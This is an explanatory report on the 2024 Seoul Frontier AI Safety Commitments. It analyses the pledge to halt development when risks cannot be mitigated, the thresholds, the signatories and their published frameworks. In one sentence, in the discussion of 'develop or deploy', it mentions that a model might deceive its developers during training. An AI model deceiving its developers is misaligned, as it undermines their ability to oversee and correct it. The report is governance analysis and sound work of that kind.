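# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the pledge to halt when risks cannot be mitigated

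## What did the companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by artificial intelligence (AI) developers to manage the most severe risks of their most powerful models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Sixteen companies signed at the start and four joined later. Each promised to publish a document by the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining at what level it would treat risks from its models as intolerable and how it would keep them below that level.

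The companies' most demanding promise was the halt pledge. If mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring the risks under the thresholds, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge begins with the words "In the extreme" and is the last sentence of the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs in the full text, which survives in an archived copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

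### The vocabulary

The Commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that met this definition in May 2024 stops meeting it as stronger models appear, and every promise applies only to frontier models. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks, where it sets its limits, and what it does when it reaches them.

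A household example illustrates the other terms. A family has a garden pool and a small child who cannot yet open the back door. The parents agree in advance that once the child can reach the handle, they will put a locked fence around the pool, and that if no fence would be adequate, they will drain it. The child's ability to reach the handle is a capability threshold, which anyone can test but which is only a proxy for the danger. The parents could instead have chosen a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident, which is closer to what they care about but much harder to check. The fence is a mitigation, or safeguard. The residual risk is the danger that remains once the fence is up, since someone may leave the gate open or the child may learn to climb. Draining the pool corresponds to the halt pledge.

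A capability threshold might be an AI model's ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Mitigations include training the model to refuse such requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The Commitments let a company base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors such as existing safeguards and the setting in which people will use the model.

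The parents' rule is an if-then promise. For an AI company, the promise is that if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer the Carnegie Endowment published four months after Seoul, Holden Karnofsky presents such promises as a way to prepare for dangers that models at the time could not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Much of their appeal is that a company that doubts the danger can still sign, because it needs the expensive mitigations only if the capability appears.

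### Where the wording came from

This kind of commitment was less than a year old when the companies signed. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* credits it to METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities), the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

The government's part began before the Bletchley summit. On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit opened, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies at the request of the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", includes most of the elements of the later Seoul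 text: risk thresholds set in advance, specific mitigations for each threshold, a reassessment of the remaining risk after mitigation, and preparations to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready. The government stressed that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of practices.

The 2023 paper was more exacting about measurement than the Seoul commitments. It recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also recommended setting lower "buffer" thresholds as a safety margin, and telling the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before its deployment. In Seoul, the companies agreed only that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and they left out the buffer thresholds and the notifications. But they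 went further than the paper on stopping, committing not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be mitigated, where the paper had recommended preparing to pause.

The Commitments also drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). These were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. The Commitments therefore asked those three companies to continue work they had begun, while most of the other signatories still had to write a framework.

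### The eight paragraphs

At the start of the Commitments, the signatories promise to demonstrate how they have kept to the text by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A company may change its approach as the science develops, but it must then publish an update explaining the change and the reasons for it. This applies to every later rewrite of a framework.

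The signatories also affirm practices that were already familiar in the industry. They promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

The numbered paragraphs sit under three "outcomes". The first outcome, effective risk management, takes up five of them:

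- **I.** The companies assess the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close a model comes. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments "as appropriate".
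- **III.** They describe the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. A company goes on developing or deploying only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. The halt pledge closes the paragraph.
- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is accountability. In its only paragraph, VI, the companies promise to keep the first five commitments and to assign the people and resources needed to do so. The third is transparency. In paragraph VII, they promise to report publicly on how they carry out the first six, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they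 promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in judging their risks, their framework and their adherence to it, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

### The signatories

The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, so the table groups the twenty companies by that country.

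| Headquarters | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
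| France | Mistral AI | none |

The second date is when the UK government updated the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The update note mentions only "additional organisations", but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four names the same day, three days before the Paris summit. Neither source gives the day each of the four agreed.

The twenty signatories do different kinds of work. NVIDIA mainly designs the chips on which others train and run their models. Magic, a Californian company, aims to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding, and the Technology Innovation Institute releases its language models for free. The companies that joined in 2025 raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, whose new app had just made NVIDIA's share price fall sharply, is not a signatory. Alibaba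 and Tencent, which had both invested in Zhipu.ai and MiniMax according to MLex, are not signatories either.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025.

### Other documents from the same summit

The Seoul summit produced several easily confused texts in two days, and governments signed two of them. In one, the Seoul Declaration of 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union set out shared aims for AI policy. They mention the companies' promise only in the third paragraph, where they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" without adopting the commitments or offering to police them (UK government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024).

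The Seoul Ministerial Statement followed on 22 May, backed by ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union. Both texts appear in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The thresholds in the ministers' statement are easily confused with the companies' own, but they are ones that governments hoped to work out with companies and researchers before the French summit. China sent representatives to Seoul but signed neither text, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the companies' commitments.

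The Commitments are most likely to be confused with a second corporate promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May. *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), the text in "The World and Japan" Database, commits the companies to responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI, and also covers watermarking, support for small firms and training talent. It sets no thresholds and includes no promise to stop anything. Fourteen companies agreed to it in May, and Cisco joined in August 2024. Eight of the fourteen had also signed the Commitments the day before: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six, Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom, have not made the halt pledge. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* (2024) covered the Business Pledge, but its description of more than a dozen leading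 AI firms promising at a global summit to develop their technology safely fits either document.

### Reception in May 2024

The hosts presented the Commitments as a breakthrough. In the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it "a world first" that so many companies from so many places had agreed to the same commitments. He said the agreement set a precedent for global standards. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, expected the text to become a best practice for the industry worldwide.

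Twelve executives of signatory companies also supplied statements. They discussed best practice, transparency and the balance between safety and innovation, but none mentioned halting. Nick Clegg of Meta also mentioned the company's new open-source model, Llama 3.

Independent researchers paid more attention to that part. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly praised the commitment to halt, and added that the promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought it vital to get international agreement on "red lines" beyond which development without adequate mitigation would endanger the public, and was glad that so many parties had agreed to set some. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the text to help the public judge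 whether individual companies were doing enough. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted the commitments to be supported "for actions" as well as welcomed in principle, and argued that thresholds must be interoperable across companies and countries. All four statements come from the government's press release, which was unlikely to include anyone who thought the exercise pointless.

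Other assessments were less enthusiastic. NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* pointed out that this was neither regulation nor legislation, and that the outcomes matched what most frontier companies were already doing. That is fair for much of the text but less so for the halt pledge, which the firm's comment on risk management, accountability and transparency doesn't mention. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* brought up the companies' record. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this record, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

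People were already describing the pledge in different ways. On the first day, the UK government wrote that companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Bengio understood the companies to have promised to "halt their models where they present extreme risks until they can make them safe". A day later, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan spoke of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", which leaves out development. A company could meet Donelan's version but break the pledge it had signed by training a dangerous model and keeping it in-house.

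## When exactly does the pledge require a company to stop?

The halt pledge is the last in a series of promises that begins two paragraphs earlier. It requires a company to halt only if four conditions are all met: the company has set a threshold, its model meets that threshold, mitigations "cannot be applied" to lower the risk enough, and the residual risk therefore stays at or above the threshold. If any condition is not met, the halt pledge does not apply, though another promise may. For instance, a company that never sets a threshold breaks paragraph II, but the halt pledge would not require it to stop.

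### From the threshold to the halt

The words "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II mean that no capability is off limits if the company can contain the danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, groups the Commitments with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, though the Seoul wording is closer to managing risks than prohibiting them. Those treaties rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition instead of management.

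The paragraph also does not specify who decides whether a risk is intolerable. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, adds the words "by it", meaning by each company. That must be right, since the company writes the framework. The thresholds should also fit any international agreements that the company's home government has joined.

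In the first sentence of Paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" when risks meet or exceed a threshold. Under the second, which can be called the residual-risk rule, those processes let a company continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The third and last sentence is the halt pledge, a direct promise about what the company will do, whereas the residual-risk rule covers what its procedures will contain.

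The pledge is easy to interpret if the threshold is a level of risk. But nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared use capability thresholds, and safeguards often don't reduce a model's capabilities. A model that met a capability threshold might never get back below it, so the pledge, taken literally, would require the company to halt however good its safeguards were. The usual understanding is more lenient. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a company may go ahead if the model's capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safety measures are in place. Once a model crosses the threshold, whether the company must halt therefore depends on a further judgement about the remaining risk.

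Companies seldom put a number on that further judgement. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says risk thresholds are often implicit in a company's decision to restrict access, add monitoring or delay a release, rather than based on measured evidence of harm. The OECD reports that experts who discussed thresholds around the Paris summit also found it hard to translate between risk and capability.

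### Reading the halt pledge word by word

"In the extreme" is better read as describing the case where all mitigations fail than as an extra condition. If it were an extra condition, a company could admit that its safeguards had failed and still deny that the case was extreme. The UK government's press release uses the phrase "in the most extreme circumstances", followed by the same condition about mitigations.

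The word "cannot" is harder to interpret. Suppose a company knows how to build a safeguard but needs four months to do it. The halt pledge does not apply, because the company can still apply the mitigation later. The company should nevertheless wait under the residual-risk rule, which relies on its own procedures. If it could not build the safeguard at all, the explicit commitment to halt would require it to stop.

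"Cannot" in the pledge is better read as "cannot with anything now available". A strict reading might never require a company to stop, because nobody can prove that no safeguard will ever work. Yoshua Bengio used the looser reading when he spoke of halting models until companies can make them safe. Microsoft apparently did too, since its framework promises a pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk".

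The text also does not mention cost. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But Koessler and colleagues explain that industries using this principle usually apply it only below an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable. The halt pledge contains only the upper limit, so a company that rejects a safeguard as too expensive gains no permission to exceed that limit.

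In ordinary English, a promise not to "develop or deploy" rules out both activities, which are dangerous in different ways. METR explains that deployment makes a dangerous capability available to people who would misuse it. Further training is dangerous if thieves could take the weights, and some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may only become apparent during training.

However, a company can count keeping a model in-house as a mitigation. If that alone brings the risk below the threshold, the duty to halt does not arise, because it applies only when mitigations cannot keep the risk that low. A company that trains a dangerous model but does not release it therefore breaks the pledge only if the risk exceeds the threshold even in-house.

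The words "at all" rule out half-measures, such as a small trial release, only once the company has found that they would not be enough. The pledge applies to "a model or system", so the company may keep training its other models. It also need not delete the one it has halted. It is unclear whether the company may keep working on the halted model to make it safer. A ban on all development would rule out retraining that might solve the problem. Meta's framework sensibly lets staff investigate mitigations while further development stops.

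### The rule as an inequality

Let R be the risk a model would pose without safeguards, m the share of that risk that safeguards remove, and T the threshold. The residual risk is R × (1 − m), and the company may proceed if

R × (1 − m) < T

The pledge requires a company to stop when it has no way to develop or release the model, using any safeguards available to it, that would keep the residual risk below the threshold. A residual risk equal to the threshold is also too high.

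Here is an example in which every number is invented. A company decides that it will not tolerate a chance of 1% a year or more that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills a thousand people. Its analysts put the chance without safeguards at 5% a year. Refusal training and monitoring remove 70% of that, which leaves 5% × 0.3 = 1.5%. This is above the threshold, and the company would have to remove more than 80% of the original risk to get below it. (A threshold of 1% makes the arithmetic easy but would be lax elsewhere. In the British nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year.)

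The company may not release the model as it stands, but it does not yet have to halt for good. It has several options.

| What the company does next | Invented effect | Residual risk | Threshold | May it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | none | 1.5% | 1% | No |
| Adds safeguards | They now remove 84% of the risk | 0.8% | 1% | Yes |
| Restricts access to vetted users | Halves the remaining risk | 0.75% | 1% | Yes, in that form |
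| Delays while society improves its defences | Risk without safeguards falls from 5% to 3% | 0.9% | 1% | Yes, after the delay |
| Revises the threshold | Threshold rises to 2% | 1.5% | 2% | Yes, if the revision is legitimate |

The halt pledge applies only if all of these fail. Restricting access is especially useful because whether a model passes can depend on how it is released. If a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards, as the UK government warned in its 2023 paper. The company could therefore find that it must not publish the weights but may sell access to the model through its own servers, in which case the pledge would not require it to halt.

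Delaying is a kind of stop and may look just like a halt from outside, but a company that delays expects a safeguard to become available or the world to become safer.

The table leaves out the easiest option, which is to redo the risk estimate. The fall from 5% to 3% could come from better defences or from a more optimistic analyst. Koessler and colleagues warn that fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance increases the incentive to produce low estimates. The Commitments offer little protection against this, because the company itself chooses the threshold, measures the model, estimates what the safeguards achieve and decides whether anything else could work. In paragraph I the signatories agree that they "should" consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate", but no outsider's finding can compel a halt.

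In safety engineering, someone inside the organisation normally makes the final decision. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, a "risk owner" chooses whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. But developers in safety-critical industries would have to document everything they did to deal with that risk. The transparency the AI companies promise in paragraph VII is much less strict.

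Uncertainty about the risk makes the pledge even harder to apply. Suppose the company can say only that the residual risk is between 0.5% and 2.5%. Under the residual-risk rule it should wait, because it cannot honestly assess that the risk is below 1%. Under the halt pledge the answer is less clear, because nobody has established that mitigations cannot work. Companies have already had to act on inconclusive tests. The second full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies whose tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released those models with additional safeguards. That is consistent with the Commitments if the safeguards were good enough, and the companies themselves judged that they were.

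### Models that the text may not reach

The pledge covers only models at the frontier, so its scope changes as the frontier moves. The UK government's 2023 paper had compared models with "today's most advanced models", and Koessler and colleagues noticed that the Seoul definition drops "today's". A leading company might shelve a model as too dangerous, and a company a year behind might then build an equally capable one. If other developers have moved ahead in the meantime, the second company's model is not at the frontier and the pledge does not cover it, although it may be just as useful to someone making a weapon.

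Less capable models are left out because the UK government did not design the practices in its 2023 paper for them and wanted to avoid stifling innovation among the many firms that build them. The exclusion works well for models that were never dangerous, but less well when a signatory reaches a dangerous capability after other companies have.

The pledge is also unclear about models already in use. If "deploy" means launching a model, a company that discovers the danger after launch has nothing left to halt. If it means keeping a service running, the company must switch the service off. The words "further develop and deploy" in the residual-risk rule support the second reading, as does the promise in paragraph I to assess risks across a model's life. But the commitments do not explicitly require a company to withdraw a model. The 2023 paper was more explicit, recommending that companies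 prepare to "reduce access to deployed models" and warn customers that this might happen. According to METR, Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its own policy to "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a weaker one if interim measures were not enough.

The halt pledge covers developing and deploying a model, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from external release and from development, in which a tool is not yet operational. Under these definitions, a finished model that writes code for a company's own engineers is no longer in development, and it is not deployed either if "deploy" in the pledge means release to customers.

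The hosts probably did not intend this, since the UK government's 2023 paper lists internal use as an example of small-scale deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) also applies "deployment" to use inside the developer. But others treat internal use as separate from deployment. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, refers to a decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which would be redundant if "deploy" already covered extensive internal use. Company frameworks are ambiguous too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy an unsafe model extends to internal use.

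The gap matters because internal models can be the riskier ones. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run them with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. It would have helped if the pledge also mentioned use, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Signatories to that code promise to proceed with a model's development, its marketing "and/or the use of the model" only if the risks are acceptable.

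### Approaches that "may evolve"

The broadest qualification, which comes before the numbered paragraphs, is that the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". A company can change its approach without permission or advance notice, as long as it publishes its reasons.

The commitments can be read in two ways on how much a company's "approach" may evolve. On a narrow reading, a company may change its tests, thresholds and safeguards but must still halt if they fail. On a broad reading, it may also drop the pledge to halt, since that pledge is in paragraph IV and is therefore part of the approach. The wording gives the broad reading some support, because under Outcome 1 companies need only "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which a company could claim to do without ever promising to stop.

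Two details favour the narrow reading. In paragraph VI the companies promise to adhere to "the commitments outlined in I-V", which is a strange way to describe things they may drop at will. And the stated ground for change is the state of the science, so a new finding about biological risk would qualify but a rival's product launch, on its face, would not. (Whether any actual revision broke the promise depends on the reasons the company gave.)

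The word "pre-defined" in paragraph IV also limits when a company can change its thresholds. In the invented example, the company raises its threshold from 1% to 2% after finding that its model scores 1.5%, so the new threshold is not pre-defined for that model in any useful sense. But the text sets no minimum time between setting a threshold and assessing a model, so a company could revise its framework the day before assessing its model.

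Supporters of the Commitments saw flexibility as a strength. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" that they emphasised refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, welcomed room for change "as the landscape evolves". Their view had merit because the first thresholds were educated guesses, and some may have been too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. They recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them alone, because risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule. A company that could not change a bad threshold might halt a harmless model or keep relying on a test that misses a dangerous one.

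But much of a threshold's value comes from being fixed in advance. Koessler and colleagues also argue that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that developers "pre-commit" through their safety frameworks. That commitment is weak if a company can rewrite the threshold when the capability appears. Rewriting is also far easier than the alternatives, since a new safeguard may take months, while a new threshold takes only a public update.

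The two arguments are mostly about revisions made at different times. A company that revises a threshold before it knows how its next model performs is learning from the science, but one that revises it after the model fails a test is more likely making an excuse. The signatories could have agreed to apply a looser threshold only to models they had not yet tested, but they didn't. The text allows both kinds of revision as long as the company publishes its reasons.

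### A test for real events

Companies delay and cancel models all the time, because the models disappoint, the chips are late or a lawyer objects. To count as an invocation of the halt pledge, an event should meet four conditions:

1. The model met a threshold the company had stated, or the company could not rule out that it had.
2. The company judged its available mitigations insufficient.
3. It stopped developing or deploying the model.
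4. It gave the insufficient mitigations as its reason.

The first condition allows for doubt, which matches how companies meet thresholds in practice, as the biological tests of 2025 show. The releases that followed those tests met the first condition but not the next two, because the companies judged that extra safeguards were enough.

A temporary stop counts as halting, since "cannot" makes little sense if it means "never". Stopping only development or only deployment also counts, which makes the test more lenient than the pledge, in which the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. A limited release does not count if the company judged that the limits made the model safe enough, because the company has then found a mitigation that works.

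The test requires a stated reason because outsiders can rarely see a company's risk estimates, and without a reason, any late product could be mistaken for a deliberate halt over safety. The test may therefore miss some genuine halts, because it excludes companies that shelve a dangerous model without telling anyone.

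## Which signatories published a framework, and which did not?

The halt pledge has no effect on a company that has not set thresholds. The signatories had promised to publish theirs in safety frameworks by the Paris summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, two had published documents that usually aren't counted as frameworks, and six had published neither.

### The count at the deadline

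The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, checked the sixteen original signatories against the deadline of 10 February 2025. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gives each company a letter grade for the quality of its written policy and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out. Nine days after the deadline, the group announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

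Meta and xAI, two of the ten companies that might seem to have published nothing, both appear in an early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of published frameworks, though METR marked xAI's as a draft. The copy probably dates from before mid-April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, because it still lists that version. By then, METR had found eleven frameworks, ten from original signatories and one from Magic, which signed later.

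Together, the two sources suggest that six of the original sixteen signatories met every component, four published something that fell short, and six published no framework. The last six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They are presumably also the six that received an F, though The Midas Project did not name those companies in its announcement.

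The grades are the strict opinion of one watchdog, the Midas Project, which found the thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. For the halt pledge, the number of companies that published a framework matters more than the grades, because outsiders can compare a model with even a vague threshold.

### Twelve of twenty

Only NVIDIA moved from one list to the other during the rest of 2025. The later copy of METR's index accounts for all twenty signatories as follows.

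| Signatory | What it had published by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
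| Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No safety framework |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, also covers twelve companies. This only weakly confirms the number, because the study refers readers to METR for a list of frameworks.

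A company may also publish a framework before putting all of it into practice. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute and a panel of outside experts grade nine leading developers, records how far the signatories among them had implemented their frameworks by 3 June 2026. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Google DeepMind disagreed, telling the institute in a survey that everything its framework required was already in operation. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

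### Why IBM and Samsung usually don't count

Some counts put the number of signatories without a framework at six, and others put it at eight because they include IBM and Samsung. Both companies published something, but not the framework for severe risks that they had promised.

METR explains that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for managing severe risks. A company can have a thorough process for checking its products for bias or privacy problems without setting a level of risk at which it would stop building a model.

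METR lists Samsung's document separately without giving a reason, but the title suggests it is because the document covers on-device AI. Such AI runs on the phone or appliance itself, whereas the most capable models, which the Commitments cover, run in data centres. A framework for on-device AI therefore has little relevance to those models.

Six signatories therefore published no safety framework at all, and eight published none for severe risks. Eight is the better figure to use for the halt pledge.

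### Mistral and the frameworks that only regulators see

Mistral AI is the most prominent Western company among the six. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still had no public framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies it graded. In the section of its grading sheets describing each company's framework, it had to fill Mistral's column with passages from the Seoul Commitments.

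Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have explained the delay. The institute judges that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. That attitude would explain the missing framework, but not why the company signed the commitments.

Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give a "safety and security framework" to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees their models. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, they must also give the office a report on each model by the time they release it. Zhang and colleagues explain that these frameworks should divide risks into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.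 A company that filed one would therefore have thresholds of a sort to which the halt pledge could apply.

These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act, so Mistral has to file a framework only if it has such a model. The same is true of IBM, which has also signed the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Both companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Even if both have filed one, that would not keep the promise. The exception for sensitive details can hardly cover the whole document.

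Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. IBM or Inflection AI would have to publish one under this law only if it counted as a large frontier developer.

### Zhipu, and the reason it gave

Like Mistral, Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai) had published no framework by June 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

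Unlike Mistral, Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and under control. Z.ai replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and "many uncertainties" remained about the solutions. The question was about a broader plan than a safety framework, but this reply is the closest any of the six comes to publicly explaining why it has not published one.

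Uncertainty isn't a strong reason for missing the Seoul deadline. Z.ai could have revised its framework later, and twelve other signatories published theirs despite facing the same uncertainties.

Z.ai has prepared for emergencies even though it has not published a framework, if its survey answers are accurate. It reported a documented emergency plan with a threshold for activating it, staff on call at all hours, and a tested ability to return every user to an earlier model within twelve hours. These measures would help after something had gone wrong, but a threshold for declaring an emergency is different from one that stops a company from building or releasing a model.

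Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No other leader of the nine companies in the index signed. Yet Z.ai has published no limit on its own models.

### The other four

METR found in December 2025 that 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute had no framework, but any of them may have published one since.

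Every signatory promised to publish a framework, which is supposed to be ready before a dangerous model exists. These companies could argue that they do not build frontier models and so have nothing to set thresholds for. That might excuse them from testing a particular model, but not from publishing a framework. Cohere, G42 and Naver all published one, though none is among the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute grades. METR has also written an example framework for companies that have not reached the frontier.

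### The Chinese industry commitments

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, is among the twelve. But in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of voluntary promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues list Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among them, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Zhipu also signed. Five more companies joined when the text was updated in July 2025.

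The companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix security weaknesses promptly. The 2025 version adds a promise to strengthen assessments of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues say this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

A Carnegie Endowment article, linked in the early copy of METR's index, describes how these commitments mirror the ones from Seoul. The resemblance is clear for testing but much weaker for thresholds. The nearest equivalent to a threshold is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and the Future of Life Institute marks the Chinese text "not applicable" on turning such limits into measurable thresholds. A company could keep all the promises that Zhang and colleagues describe without deciding when it would stop.

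The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a closer equivalent in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework is meant as an example for other developers to adopt, so Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have had a Chinese framework to work from since its release.

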